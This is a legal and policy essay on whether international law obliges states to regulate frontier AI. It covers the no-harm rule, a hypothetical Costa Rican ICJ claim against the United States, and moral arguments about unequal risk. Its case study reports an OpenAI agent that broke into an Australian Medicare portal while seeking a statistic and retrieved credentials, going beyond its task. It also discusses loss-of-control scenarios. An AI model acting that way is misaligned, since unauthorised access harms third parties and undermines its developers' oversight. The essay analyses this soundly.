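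The late warning looks more like a breach of the older law than any other part of the incident. That law includes Albania's duty to warn of the mines and the treaty on prompt notice adopted after Chernobyl. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that Australia might never have discovered the intrusion without the company's email.

The email was also incomplete. It reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but OpenAI's statement 18 days later listed credentials among what the model had retrieved. Kwon said that the company had waited to understand more of the facts, and that it had since learned to inform people "even with partial information". The Chernobyl treaty likewise requires a state to report what it knows at once and add to the report later.

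OpenAI had several chances to raise the matter sooner. Besides Altman's meeting with Marles, its head of global policy met senior Australian officials on 14 September, four days after the email, and apparently did not mention the incident either. Two days later OpenAI published a new policy on reporting such incidents, with several examples, but left out the Australian one. Marles said he did not know what Altman had known when they met, so the failure to raise it may have been due to poor communication within the company rather than concealment.

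None of this puts the United States in breach, because the duty to warn falls on a state that knows or should know of the danger, and only the company is known to have been aware of it. Under the Pulp Mills judgment, however, the company's email could not have replaced a warning from the American government. A government that does not require its companies to report incidents will rarely learn enough to warn anyone. Australia could argue that failing to require such reports is itself a lack of due diligence, since under the climate opinion, states are expected to search actively for information about risks. This seems to be the most promising claim, because the American government could easily have required reports, but Australia would still have to show that the no-harm rule covers digital harm.

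### Does it matter that nobody intended the act?

Kwon told the inquiry that agents can be used "in an accidental way, which is what happened here". The lack of intent makes little difference under the no-harm rule. According to the ILC's commentary on state responsibility, a state can break international law unintentionally unless the particular rule requires intent, and the duty of prevention does not. The Trail smelter's damage to crops in Washington was also unintended.

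Lack of intent matters more under some neighbouring rules:

- Ireland's version of due diligence in cyberspace, which concerns intended harm, would not cover an agent whose developers wanted only a statistic.
- The UN Charter bans the use of force, and lawyers disagree about whether a state can violate that ban by accident. The answer would not settle anything about the no-harm rule, which concerns care and not force. In any case, an intrusion that destroyed nothing and hurt nobody would fall well short of a use of force.
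- Criminal law usually requires a guilty mind. Under Australia's criminal code, the main offence of unauthorised access requires a person to intend the access and to know that it is unauthorised. Prosecutors would struggle to prove this against employees who did not learn what the model had done until August.

Intent also affects how a victim interprets an intrusion. Alpert points out that if the agent had belonged to a Russian or Chinese organisation, Australia would have assumed that a government had chosen to attack it. Hugging Face made a similar mistake about its own intruder. Australia had time to investigate, but Alpert worries that in a military crisis leaders might have only minutes to decide whether they were under attack. A state that takes countermeasures because of such a mistake does so at its own risk, since they are unlawful if the other state broke no rule.

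### How Australia responded

Albanese made his announcement while attending the UN General Assembly, in a week when governments there were arguing about control of frontier AI. He set up a taskforce, led by his own department, to review the incident urgently. He also referred it to a parliamentary committee on AI and asked for advice on whether anyone had committed an offence that the government should refer to the federal police. In early October the government was still considering whether the intrusion had broken Australian law.

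The Australian government also addressed its own weaknesses, telling departments to urgently review the security of outdated computer systems, according to CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026). Kwon had called the intrusion "not super-sophisticated", which suggests that a better-protected portal might have withstood it. A lawyer defending the United States against a claim would surely make the same point, much as Canada partly blamed bad logging for the condition of Washington's forests.

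On 10 November the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. One is to consider requiring AI safety incidents to be reported within a deadline. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) stresses that this does not yet create any new duty. The government kept the review's findings private, according to *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) on Bot Mutiny, a site that tracks AI incidents. The government also plans a dedicated regulator and "significant penalties", Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports, and expects to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027. Both OpenAI and Anthropic said they would welcome compulsory reporting.

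The review also called for options for a "failure to prevent" offence. Australia already has one for foreign bribery, under which a company is guilty if someone working for it pays a bribe, unless it had adequate procedures to prevent this. With a similar offence for AI, prosecutors would not have to prove that anyone meant the agent to break in. A company's liability would depend on its precautions, much as a state's does under the no-harm rule.

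There appears to be no public record of Australia making a claim or formal protest against the United States over the incident. Albanese called Altman, not the American president, to express Australia's "extreme concern". OpenAI apologised and voluntarily promised a taskforce of outside experts in Australia and credits from a fund for cyber defence, none of which is reparation from a state.

Australia had good reasons to deal with OpenAI directly. The harm was small, the company was cooperating, and a legal claim against the United States would have been weak. The United States is also Australia's main military ally and does not accept the ICJ's jurisdiction in advance. Australia's silence is therefore weak evidence of whether it thinks a duty exists. But Australia missed an unusually clear opportunity to influence custom. It could have sent Washington a short diplomatic note asking what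 the government knew and what it required of its laboratories. This would have taken little effort and given other states an example to cite.

### Small harms and catastrophic ones

The incident illustrates a kind of harm that may become common. An agent doing a routine research task can harm a foreign organisation that never agreed to deal with it, and the victim may not find out unless the developer tells it. Existing international law does little about this, mainly because each harm is too small. Domestic law seems more useful because Australia can fine a company that does business there, and require it to report incidents by a deadline, without proving that the United States did anything wrong.

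These methods work only if the victim survives and can respond. OpenAI took 84 days to tell Australia, and the delay did little lasting damage because the stolen files were not very sensitive. If the agent had reached the controls of a power grid or a pathogen laboratory, even a report within a day might have come too late to help.

The intrusion is much weaker evidence about how likely such a catastrophe is. The model was still looking for the statistic it had been asked to find, and there is no sign that it resisted correction or pursued a goal of its own. Getting into a poorly protected website is far easier than disabling a country's infrastructure. People worried about loss of control can fairly point out that OpenAI failed to notice for almost two months that its model had gone beyond the limits of its task, and sceptics can fairly reply that the company did eventually find the problem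 and tighten its safeguards. But one intrusion into a statistics portal is not enough for either side to estimate the probability of a disaster.

The intrusion makes it harder for a government to claim later that it did not know of the danger. Before 2026, a developer state could have described autonomous break-ins by AI agents as theoretical. Anthropic's envoy told the Australian inquiry that some of these risks "are no longer theoretical". If a more serious intrusion follows, the Medicare case will be evidence that it was foreseeable.

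## A claim against AGI development, tested element by element

Suppose that Costa Rica sues the United States in the ICJ over frontier AI before any catastrophe has happened. Costa Rica would be a natural claimant. It hosts no frontier developer, its government already holds that the no-harm rule covers non-physical harm, and it learned from the San Juan River cases that a state can break the law merely by failing to assess a risk. Suppose also that the United States has consented to the case, which it need not do, and that Costa Rica has already sent a diplomatic note naming the conduct it considers unlawful. It asks the Court to find that the United States:

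1. let companies train frontier AI without a proper study of the danger to people abroad;
2. neither warned nor consulted the states at risk;
3. failed to take appropriate measures against a catastrophe caused by loss of control or misuse.

The complaints about the study and the warning are procedural, while the complaint about measures is that the United States neglected prevention itself. A claim against China would be much the same.

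### Does the rule cover this harm?

The United States would probably first dispute the scope of the rule. The ILC limited its articles on prevention to harm from an activity's physical consequences, and the ICJ has stated the rule only for the environment. A trained model is a file of numbers that anyone who has it can copy. If a terrorist used one to design a pathogen, American lawyers would cite the ILC's example of a weapons store, where the articles cover an explosion at the store but not the use of the weapons in a war.

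Costa Rica could reply that the ILC added its limit to exclude things like interest-rate rises, and that mass death is physical harm. Loss of control resembles the explosion more than the war, because the danger comes from the system itself and nobody has to decide to use it against anyone. A purely environmental reading would protect a neighbour's river from a paper mill but not the people living beside it, and it might not cover a pathogen that killed everyone on Earth but left the forests and rivers in good condition. The ILC articles expressly cover harm to people, and the ICJ mentioned human health when it described the environment in 1996.

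Costa Rica has the better argument if people die because developers lost control of an AGI, though no court has applied the rule to software. A claim based on misuse is harder to make, because a criminal's choice comes between the developer and the deaths. The *Alabama* arbitrators did hold Britain responsible for ships that others used in war, but Britain had agreed by treaty to the standard they applied. If Costa Rica complained only of lost jobs or a fall in share prices, it would almost certainly lose.

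### The right to life as another basis

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, offer a way round the dispute about physical consequences. They argue that human rights law already obliges states to regulate AI:

1. The precautionary principle began in environmental law but now applies to other grave and uncertain dangers, including those to human health.
2. The right to life obliges a state to protect people from foreseeable threats as well as not to kill them, even if the threat comes from a private company.
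3. Precaution settles how much evidence a state may wait for, so a lack of scientific consensus does not excuse it.
4. The duty extends to people abroad if the threat comes from the state's territory.
5. States must therefore assess the danger from AI and regulate those who develop it.

Under this argument, the form of the threat doesn't matter. The European Court of Human Rights has applied the right to life to a mudslide. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the main treaty on civil and political rights, lists disease and traffic accidents among the threats that states must address. The European Court also requires states to regulate the "licensing, setting up, operation, security and supervision" of dangerous activities, which is more specific than anything the ICJ has drawn from the no-harm rule.

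The claim is weakest on whether a state's human rights duties extend to people abroad. Druzin and colleagues rely mainly on a 2017 advisory opinion of the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, which held that a state can be responsible for significant damage to people abroad from activities on its territory. But the United States never ratified the convention that this court interprets. In April 2024, the European Court of Human Rights rejected a claim by six young people in Portugal against 32 other countries over greenhouse gas emissions, because the applicants were outside those countries' jurisdiction. The United States reads the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights as protecting only people on its own territory, and China has signed the covenant but not ratified it. The right to life is also customary law, but both governments would dispute its reach across borders.

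Druzin and colleagues cite a 2022 decision on the Torres Strait Islanders, in which the Human Rights Committee considered threats from rising seas 10 to 15 years ahead. The decision is weaker support for a claim against AGI development than it looks. The Committee upheld the islanders' complaint on other rights but found no violation of the right to life, partly because Australia still had time to act. A developer state would surely use that decision to defend itself if experts expected AGI to become dangerous only in the 2030s.

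The claim that precaution has become a general principle is also doubtful, and Druzin and colleagues acknowledge the authorities against them. In 1998 the appeal body of the World Trade Organization (WTO) said that, at least outside environmental law, the principle still awaited "authoritative formulation". A WTO panel said in 2006 that no international court had yet recognised it as a general rule. The ICJ has since made precaution part of due diligence, but in an opinion about the climate. Costa Rica should therefore use the right to life to support its claim under the no-harm rule, not to replace it. Human rights law has one practical advantage, because its monitoring bodies can question a government that would never agree to appear before the ICJ.

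### A small, disputed chance of total loss

Costa Rica would next have to show that the risk is real. The ILC's definition includes a low probability of disastrous harm, but it sets no threshold below which a court may ignore the risk. If judges multiplied probability by harm, a one-in-a-million chance of killing 8.3 billion people would count as 8,300 expected deaths. Almost any alleged risk of human extinction would then justify a lawsuit, so courts need some way to dismiss the fanciful ones.

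Courts have faced this kind of problem before. Between 2008 and 2010, opponents of the Large Hadron Collider, who feared it could create a black hole, sued to stop it. The collider is a 27-kilometre ring near Geneva in which the European research organisation CERN smashes particles together. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a law article about the American suit, calls it the world's most extreme application for a preliminary injunction and points out that the most relevant evidence would be at the centre of a black hole.

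Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner brought that suit in the federal district court in Hawaii in March 2008. *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* (2008) sets out their three fears: a black hole that would swallow the Earth, a reaction that would turn it into a lump of "strange" matter, and a runaway reaction set off by magnetic monopoles. They relied on an American statute that requires an environmental study before any "major Federal action". The government had contributed $531 million, which it put at less than a tenth of the cost of construction, and it had only a non-voting observer's seat at CERN. The judge held that this role was too small to count as a major federal action and dismissed the case. She also held that European documents on precaution did not bind the United States. She left the argument about policy to the political process and did not decide whether the collider was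 safe.

According to Tan in a technology law review, the government also argued that Sancho had no injury personal to him, because the collider could affect him only by destroying the whole world. If that were right, nobody could sue over a disaster that threatened everybody. The judge did not rule on the point. The argument would be weaker in a dispute between states, because the ICJ has accepted that any state may complain about a breach of a duty owed to all states, including the duty to prevent significant harm to the climate.

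The appeal judges dismissed the case on different grounds. In the Ninth Circuit's *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010), they required a "credible threat of harm" and held that Wagner had shown only speculative fear. They added that even if he had shown an injury, the United States did not control CERN and an American judgment could not have stopped the collider. The test does allow claims based on risk. The judges took it from a 2002 case in which farmers expected salt in river water to ruin their crops. ELR's *Central Delta Water Agency v. United States*, a summary of that case, explains that the farmers could sue before the damage occurred.

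The German courts came closer to addressing the substance of such a claim. A German woman living in Zurich, about 220 kilometres from CERN, wanted her government to press for a limit on its collision energy. In BVerfG (2010), Germany's Federal Constitutional Court accepted that the graver the possible harm, the lower the probability at which the state must act. An apocalyptic disaster must be "practically excluded" according to the state of science and technology. If scientists seriously discuss such a disaster, or experts cannot completely rule it out, the state must take suitable precautions. If the state helps create the danger, it must stop doing so.

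The complaint still failed. The court thought that citizens must accept purely hypothetical risks, because large experiments would otherwise be impossible. A claimant must give a coherent account of the danger, and a few isolated warnings are not enough. The scientists who thought a disaster possible claimed only that nobody had refuted their models, while the majority considered the scenario refuted. *German fails to prove atom-smasher will end world* (2010) quotes the court's view that "overwhelming scientific opinion" saw no danger. The judges also held that the government should weigh scientific disputes, and that courts should check only whether it has done so responsibly.

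These decisions do not bind the ICJ, but the Trail Smelter tribunal borrowed from domestic courts when it had no international precedent, and the ICJ might find the German approach useful. Costa Rica would do much better under it than the collider's opponents did. CERN could point out that cosmic rays have always caused similar collisions in the atmosphere without destroying the Earth. Nobody can offer similar reassurance about AGI, because nothing like it has existed before. The head of Anthropic has also put the chance of disaster from AI above ten per cent, which the head of CERN did not do for the collider. Agents that exceed their instructions and break into other people's computers make a loss of control easier to describe coherently, even if they are a long way from causing a catastrophe.

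Surveys of researchers also help, although advocates should quote them carefully. Druzin and colleagues report that over a third of AI researchers in a 2022 survey thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. The question was only whether this was plausible. They add that these respondents put the chance of human extinction at 10 per cent or more, but that figure seems to come from a separate survey by the research group AI Impacts, whose median answer was 5 per cent. Even a median of 5 per cent is very high for a risk of extinction, and it shows that concern among experts goes well beyond a few isolated warnings.

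The United States could answer that these numbers are guesses, since nobody has a tested method for calculating the probability of a loss of control. It could add that AI's benefits are much more certain. Druzin and colleagues quote John McGinnis, an American law professor who would postpone regulation of existential risk until regulators know more. In reply, they cite Cass Sunstein, a prominent critic of the precautionary principle who still accepts a large margin of safety for catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. Waiting is reasonable if there would be warning signs of a dangerous system while it could still be stopped. Otherwise, regulators might learn what they needed to know only from the disaster.

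A court should find the risk real enough to require investigation and precautions, because under the 2025 climate opinion a state may not ignore plausible warnings. The evidence is probably not strong enough for a court to prohibit AGI development altogether. The ICJ has refused to make the accused state prove that its project is safe. Druzin and colleagues would like developers to carry that burden, but they accept that the idea lacks sufficient international support.

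### Did the government know?

Costa Rica should find this element the easiest. The United States and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023, which recognises the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable AI models and mentions both deliberate misuse and unintended problems of control. At the same summit, according to Druzin and colleagues, China's representative called AI technologies "uncertain, unexplainable". The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 warns that powerful systems may soon bring new risks of cyberattacks and of biological and other weapons. Since the intrusions of 2026, officials have also known that AI agents can cross borders without anyone telling them to.

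The companies' own warnings add to the evidence. Koh and Walton (2026) argue in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call* that tech leaders' warnings about the dangers of AI require urgent international legal efforts to regulate it. A government might suspect that such warnings are advertising for a powerful product, but it would then have reason to check them rather than ignore them.

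American lawyers could argue that the United States had only general knowledge of the risk. Albania must have known about a particular minefield, whereas the Bletchley Declaration does not identify a dangerous model or a date. This would be a good defence to a claim based on the Corfu Channel principle. It is weaker against the no-harm rule, which also covers what a properly informed government should have known. Ignorance of what a particular laboratory was doing would help the United States only if it had tried to find out.

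### What proper care would require

Most product safety rules take effect when a company starts selling something. That is too late for frontier AI, because a model can do harm while its developer is still training or testing it. OpenAI did not plan to release the model that broke into the Australian Medicare portal. The river cases also support earlier duties, since they require a state to assess a risky project before it begins. In the Pulp Mills case the ICJ added that monitoring must continue once a project is running.

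A study done before training would have gaps, because developers cannot predict exactly what a new model will be able to do. But they can describe the planned computing power, the site's security, the limits on the model's internet access and the test results that would make them stop. The government could then require further checks during training, before employees use the model inside the company, and before its release, because a single check at the end would miss the most dangerous period if the model had already escaped.

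Biologists adopted something similar for gene-splicing at a 1975 conference at Asilomar, California. As Chesterman recounts, they agreed to match the containment of each experiment to its estimated risk and to defer experiments that they could not safely contain. Many countries soon made these precautions a legal requirement or a condition of funding. Chesterman doubts that AI researchers could repeat this success by themselves, because the biologists mostly worked for public institutions and could expect one another to respect a moratorium. He wants states to enforce a ban on uncontainable AI. The precedent helps Costa Rica because it shows that governments have regulated dangerous research without abolishing it.

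The table compares what due diligence would probably require with the main rules in the United States and China.

| Measure | Legal support | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission before a large training run | ILC articles; European decisions on the right to life | None required | None required |
| A study of possible harm abroad, which a public authority evaluates | River judgments; ILC articles | Large developers assess catastrophic risk themselves under Californian law | Security assessment of public services, mainly about content |
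| Independent testing for dangerous abilities | Due diligence in general | Voluntary federal testing | Official checks before public release, mainly about content |
| Containment and monitoring during training | Due diligence in general; Pulp Mills on monitoring | No specific federal rule | Generative AI rules exempt unreleased research |
| Reports of serious incidents | Corfu Channel; the Chernobyl treaty as an analogy | Californian law, for a narrow class of incidents | General rules on cyber incidents |
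| Notice to other states, and consultation | River judgments; ILC articles | No standing procedure | No standing procedure |

American federal rules have weakened since 2023. President Biden's executive order of that year required developers of the largest models to tell the government about their training plans and safety tests. This requirement would have given officials much of the information they needed, so Druzin and colleagues understate the order's scope when they describe it as limited to matters such as fraud, cybersecurity and jobs. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Congress has not required developers to get permission or pass a government test before training or releasing a frontier model.

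California has done more, although its governor vetoed a bill in 2024 that would have made developers assess whether a model could cause critical harm and take reasonable care to prevent it. In 2025 he signed a milder law that requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk, including the risk that a model escapes their control, and to report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. Loss of control counts as an incident only if it causes death or injury, so the Medicare intrusion would probably not have qualified. The reports go to Californian officials, who have no duty to pass them to Costa Rica.

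The United States could cite California's law in its defence, since most of the leading American developers are based in the state. But in December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. After that order, the United States would have trouble presenting such laws in The Hague as its own precautions.

American companies that sell large models in Europe must also assess and reduce systemic risks under the EU's AI Act. This helps the United States only a little, because its duty is to supervise its own companies, and the European rules apply only to those that want European customers. Costa Rica can cite the EU's rules as evidence that a government can demand such assessments without driving the industry away.

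The threat of lawsuits might partly substitute for regulation, since a company that expects to pay for harm has a reason to prevent it. But Weil (2026), in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, finds current law inadequate and proposes three changes to make companies liable for their systems' conduct and for catastrophic risks. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, also finds important gaps in liability, especially for the developers of models. Even perfect liability law would do little to deter a company from taking a small risk of killing everyone who could sue it, or of causing far more damage than it could pay for.

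China regulates AI more closely, but mostly for other purposes. Its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require security assessments and registration for services that could influence public opinion. Officials pay particular attention to political content, but a model that passes every test on forbidden political topics could still help someone make a pathogen. The measures also don't apply to research that a company has not offered to the public in China, so a laboratory could train a dangerous model without triggering them. The government's safety framework discusses loss of control, which shows awareness of the problem, but the framework is voluntary.

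### Whether minimal regulation is a breach

If the no-harm rule covers the harm, regulation this light would probably breach it. The rule requires more care from a state when the danger is more serious and when the state has greater means, and few states have greater means than the United States or China. The procedural complaints are the strongest. Neither country requires a public authority to study how frontier training might affect people abroad, and neither has a regular way of warning other governments. A state could fix both failings without stopping any research.

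The complaint about prevention itself is less certain, because reasonable governments can disagree about how much regulation is enough. A government that investigated thoroughly, published its reasons and chose light rules might be wrong without breaking the law. The German judges deferred to that kind of decision in the collider case because the government had assessed the danger, so a court would not have the same reason to defer to a government that had made no assessment.

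The United States might object that strict rules would move the work to China. This objection carries some weight in deciding which measures are appropriate, since a unilateral ban could leave the world no safer if a less careful state then took the lead. But it does not excuse a failure to assess the risk or consult other states, because doing so would give China little advantage. China could also make the same objection, and if each state could rely on the other's carelessness, the rule would require nothing of either.

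Notice and consultation raise practical difficulties. Every state is at risk, so a developer state would have to notify more than 190 others, some of them hostile. It would have to describe the danger and the precautions in general terms, but it could withhold model weights and training methods under the ILC's exception for national security and industrial secrets. The ILC's six-month wait would be awkward for companies that release several models a year, but that part of the articles is probably not customary law.

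A permanent international body would make it easier for states to share warnings. A Völkerrechtsblog post argues for an intergovernmental AI organisation because a model trained in Silicon Valley can be in use in Nairobi within seconds. Chesterman proposes an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Existing law does not require states to create either body, but a state that refused even to discuss how to share warnings would find it harder to claim that it had taken proper care.

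### A breach without an injury

The United States would point out that Costa Rica has not suffered any harm. This is no defence to the procedural complaints, and Costa Rica itself lost on that point in the case over its own road.

The law is less clear on whether a state can breach the duty of prevention before harm occurs. The United States would cite the same 2015 judgment, which required proof of significant harm, and Costa Rica would cite the climate opinion, which did not. The Human Rights Committee likewise holds that a state can violate the right to life even if nobody dies. These later statements fit the purpose of prevention better, since a duty to avoid extinction would be pointless if a state could breach it only after extinction had occurred. But judges could avoid the question by deciding the case on procedure alone, which seems the most likely outcome.

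### What the Court could order

A finding of breach might lead only to a declaration, as it did in the river cases. But a failure to assess and consult continues for as long as the training does, so the United States would also have to end that breach by carrying out the assessment, warning other states and consulting them. An order to stop a particular training run would be appropriate only if the Court found that no available precaution could make that run acceptably safe.

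Costa Rica might want an interim order to suspend the largest training runs until the judgment. The Court can make one if there is a real and imminent risk of irreparable damage to the rights in dispute. Extinction is irreparable, but Costa Rica would struggle to show that it was imminent. In 2006, Argentina asked the Court to halt construction of the pulp mills, and the Court refused by 14 votes to one because Argentina had not shown that the construction posed an imminent threat. Costa Rica would have a better chance if it asked for a narrower order, for instance one requiring the United States to preserve test records and report any escape by a model.

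The Court could also consider assurances that the breach will not happen again. The obvious assurance here would be a law requiring assessments and incident reports. In 2001 the Court ruled against the United States for failing to tell arrested Germans that they could contact their consulate, and accepted an American programme to improve compliance as a sufficient general assurance to Germany. American authorities had already executed one of the prisoners, Walter LaGrand, despite an interim order, which shows that the Court's orders may not be obeyed.

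If the United States ignored a judgment, Costa Rica might consider countermeasures short of force. It could, for example, suspend the protection that a trade treaty gives to American AI companies' patents. The rules on countermeasures are fairly strict:

- The injured state must first demand that the other comply, and must normally give notice and offer to negotiate.
- The measures must aim to bring about compliance, not to punish.
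- They must be proportionate and, as far as possible, reversible.
- They may not involve force or violate fundamental human rights.

Proportionality is hard to judge before any harm has occurred. The test compares the measures with the injury, but also takes account of the gravity of the breach and the rights at stake. Costa Rica could argue that its people's survival justifies strong pressure. The United States would reply that a missing risk assessment does not justify strong measures against its largest companies. Moderate measures, which Costa Rica could withdraw as soon as the United States carried out the assessment, would be legally safest. An exposed state may not bomb a data centre, and the Corfu Channel judgment suggests that it may not send agents to disable one either.

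Costa Rica would hurt its own economy far more than that of the United States, its largest trading partner. States that supply the industry have real leverage. The Netherlands, for instance, has ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. If the Netherlands withheld exports in breach of a trade agreement, it would have to justify this as a countermeasure or under an exception in the agreement. For a countermeasure, it might also have to show that it was itself an injured state, because the law on countermeasures by states that are not injured is unsettled.

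A state can take some protective steps without relying on the law of countermeasures. WTO judges have accepted that a government acting in good faith may base health measures on the views of a respected minority of scientists, as Druzin and colleagues note. An exposed state could probably use that principle to defend a ban on an AI product it considered unsafe. The ban would reduce the state's exposure to faulty products but would not protect it from a system that escaped from a laboratory abroad.

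Compensation would be the least useful remedy for the catastrophe at the centre of the claim. Before it happens, the only loss to compensate is perhaps the cost of emergency preparations, and if everyone dies, nobody will be left to pay or receive compensation. Compensation matters for large disasters that people survive, such as an AI-designed epidemic or a long failure of power grids. Tran (2026) concludes in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* that states will probably need pooled funds to pay for cross-border harms of this kind, and strict liability so that victims do not have to prove fault.

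The most developed model is insurance for nuclear accidents. Under the Paris Convention of 1960, as Tran describes it, the operator of a reactor is liable without proof of fault, and victims bring all their claims against the operator. Three layers of money cover the claims: at least €700 million from private insurance, €500 million from the state and €300 million from the member states together. For victims in poor countries, Tran also considers the no-fault schemes for people injured by COVID-19 vaccines, which paid compensation without a lawsuit, even in places with weak courts.

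AI fits the nuclear model imperfectly. A reactor has one obvious operator, but one company may train an AI system, another may adapt it and a third may deploy it. A small firm that deploys the system could not afford the insurance. If governments covered the largest losses, taxpayers would bear the risk while the companies kept the profits. Tran also expects rivalry between the United States and China to obstruct any agreement, and does not propose a specific institution.

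The sums are also small. The three layers of nuclear compensation total €1.5 billion, or about 18 cents for each person on Earth. A fund could still do some good before a disaster, because developers would have to pay into it and insurers could charge careless ones more. But insurers have no past losses from which to calculate a premium for extinction risk, and they would never have to pay a claim for extinction.

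## Whether the asymmetry is a moral wrong: arguments and objections

A developer state might escape the no-harm rule, for example because a court limited the rule to physical consequences, and still treat the rest of the world unjustly. A moral complaint against that state therefore needs its own basis, which could be fairness in imposing risks, democracy or the equality of states.

### Risks that run one way

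George Fletcher (1972), in *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory*, asked which accidental injuries people should have to put up with. Tort law, which deals with civil wrongs such as accidents, had two competing approaches. Under Fletcher's "paradigm of reasonableness", a court weighs the costs and benefits of the risky activity, and the victim gets no compensation if the benefits are larger. Under the "paradigm of reciprocity", which he defended, the court compares only the risks the two sides impose on each other. Victims can recover damages if the defendant exposed them to a risk greater in degree than, and "different in order" from, any they imposed on the defendant.

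Two aeroplanes in the same sky endanger each other about equally, so neither owner owes the other compensation for a collision unless someone was careless. People in the houses below do not endanger the planes, so if a plane falls on a house, the plane's owner should pay, however careful the pilot was. Fletcher found the same pattern in an English case about a reservoir that flooded a neighbour's coal mine. The mine's operator won, but Fletcher thought the operator would have lost in a textile district full of mills and reservoirs, where neighbours all exposed one another to floods. He thought such cases reflected a right to as much security as is compatible with "a like security for everyone else".

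Between states, the test compares the risks that each country's AI industry imposes on the other. American laboratories expose Costa Ricans to some chance of a catastrophe, and no Costa Rican laboratory exposes Americans to a similar risk. The United States and China endanger each other's people in much the same way, so neither has much of a complaint unless the other is unusually careless. The same American training run can therefore be unfair to Costa Rica but fair to China.

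A developer state could answer that countries impose many kinds of risk on each other and that these roughly cancel out. A new virus, for instance, could start almost anywhere. Fletcher accepted this kind of argument for household pets, whose risks to the neighbours offset one another, but not for an unruly horse brought into the city. AGI is comparable to the horse if its chance of causing extinction is anywhere near 1 per cent, but probably to the pets if that chance is one in a billion, so applying Fletcher's distinction still requires an estimate of the risk.

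Fletcher's theory also falls short of what exposed states need. He thought that society may require some people to bear more risk than others, and that the remedy is compensation, not a ban. He called compensation a "surrogate" for equal security. Since compensation would be useless after human extinction, an exposed state might infer that it is entitled to the security itself, but that goes beyond what Fletcher wrote.

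Some critics reject reciprocity altogether. Slavny (2024), in *Nonreciprocity and the Moral Basis of Liability to Compensate*, finds no convincing moral reason for it and argues that two other considerations override it: how far each side could have avoided the risk, and who benefits from the activity. Accepting this does little to weaken the exposed states' case, because their people cannot avoid a worldwide catastrophe, while a developer state can refuse to allow a training run. It is harder to settle who benefits from AGI development.

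### A say for the people affected

The democratic argument starts from the idea that people should be able to influence collective decisions that affect them, which is roughly how *The All-Affected Principle* (Fung and Gray, 2024) puts it. An Indonesian whose life may depend on American AI policy has no vote in the United States.

The usual difficulty with the all-affected principle is that who is affected depends on what the voters decide, which depends on who votes. Goodin, in *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives*, concluded that the principle must include everyone whom any possible decision might affect. Nearly everybody would then have a vote on nearly everything. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* accepts this reading as the only coherent one but objects that the principle then cannot draw the boundaries of electorates, which was its original purpose. That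 is a serious problem for decisions about a city's parking charges, but it hardly matters for extinction, which would affect everyone and so leaves no boundary to draw.

Angell and Huseby, in *The All Affected Principle*, argue that the weight of a person's vote should depend on how much the decision affects her. Extinction would kill everyone, so by this standard all votes would count about equally, and Americans would have 4 per cent of them.

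A developer state might prefer a narrower principle that gives a vote on a law only to people subject to it. Indonesians would then have no vote on American rules on AI training, because they do not have to obey them. But Goodin and Arrhenius (2024), in *Enfranchising all subjected*, find serious difficulties in even the best version of this principle and conclude that it must be supplemented with the broader one.

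Under the democratic argument, people are entitled to a say in whether AGI is developed, but not to a veto. If a world vote approved development, people who had opposed it would have a much weaker complaint. The argument is therefore an objection to how a few states are making the decision, and it leaves open whether AGI is a good idea.

### Equal states and survival

The Swiss jurist Emer de Vattel wrote in 1758 that a dwarf is as much a man as a giant, and that a small republic is no less sovereign than the most powerful kingdom. The UN Charter likewise affirms the sovereign equality of all members. From there, an exposed state can argue as follows:

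1. States are equals, so none has authority over another's existence.
2. A worldwide loss of control could end every state at once.
3. A state that permits AGI development is therefore gambling with something that does not belong to it, unless the others agree.

This argument's weakness is that it makes the government the natural complainant, although a state's survival presumably matters because of the people who live there. Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, would have the same standing as India, and a dictator could complain on behalf of people he has never consulted.

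Taken literally, the argument would also let any government veto a foreign reactor or virus laboratory. A more workable version, based on Fletcher, is that a state may impose only risks it would tolerate from every other state. The American government would hardly tolerate a project in Costa Rica with a 1 per cent chance of killing every American.

### A factory on the border

Developer states can point out that their own citizens face the same catastrophe. An AGI that escaped human control would kill people in California as readily as people in Kenya, so the United States is not exporting a danger the way a country does when it dumps toxic waste abroad.

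To test this objection, suppose that a factory's smoke exposes its own town and a village in the next country, each with 1,000 people, to the same risk of illness. Only the townspeople earn wages at the factory and can vote on whether it stays open, and they vote to keep it. The villagers seem to have a complaint that the townspeople lack, even though the smoke harms both equally. If the factory offered the villagers jobs, their complaint would weaken, and if they also got a fair vote, most of it would disappear, even with the same amount of smoke. Their complaint is about bearing the risk without a vote or a share of the benefits, so showing that everyone suffers equally does not answer it.

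Shared danger gives a government a reason to be careful, but not a strong enough one. Let *B* be the total benefit of AGI and *L* the total loss in a catastrophe, measured in the same units. Humanity breaks even when the probability of catastrophe is *B*/*L*. If a developer state gets a share *b* of the benefit, suffers a share *d* of the loss, and counts only its own people, it breaks even at (*b*/*d*) × (*B*/*L*). If the United States, with 4 per cent of the world's people, suffered 4 per cent of the loss but received half the benefit (a hypothetical figure), it would accept a risk about 12 times as high as humanity should.

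### The promise of shared benefits

That distortion would disappear if a developer state's share of the benefits matched its share of the losses. Company leaders have promised that everyone will gain. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026), a study of their essays, cites Sam Altman's promise to put AI into as many hands as possible and Dario Amodei's suggestion that AI-driven growth could raise sub-Saharan Africa to China's current income per head within a decade. But Amodei called this a dream scenario and did not expect it to happen by default.

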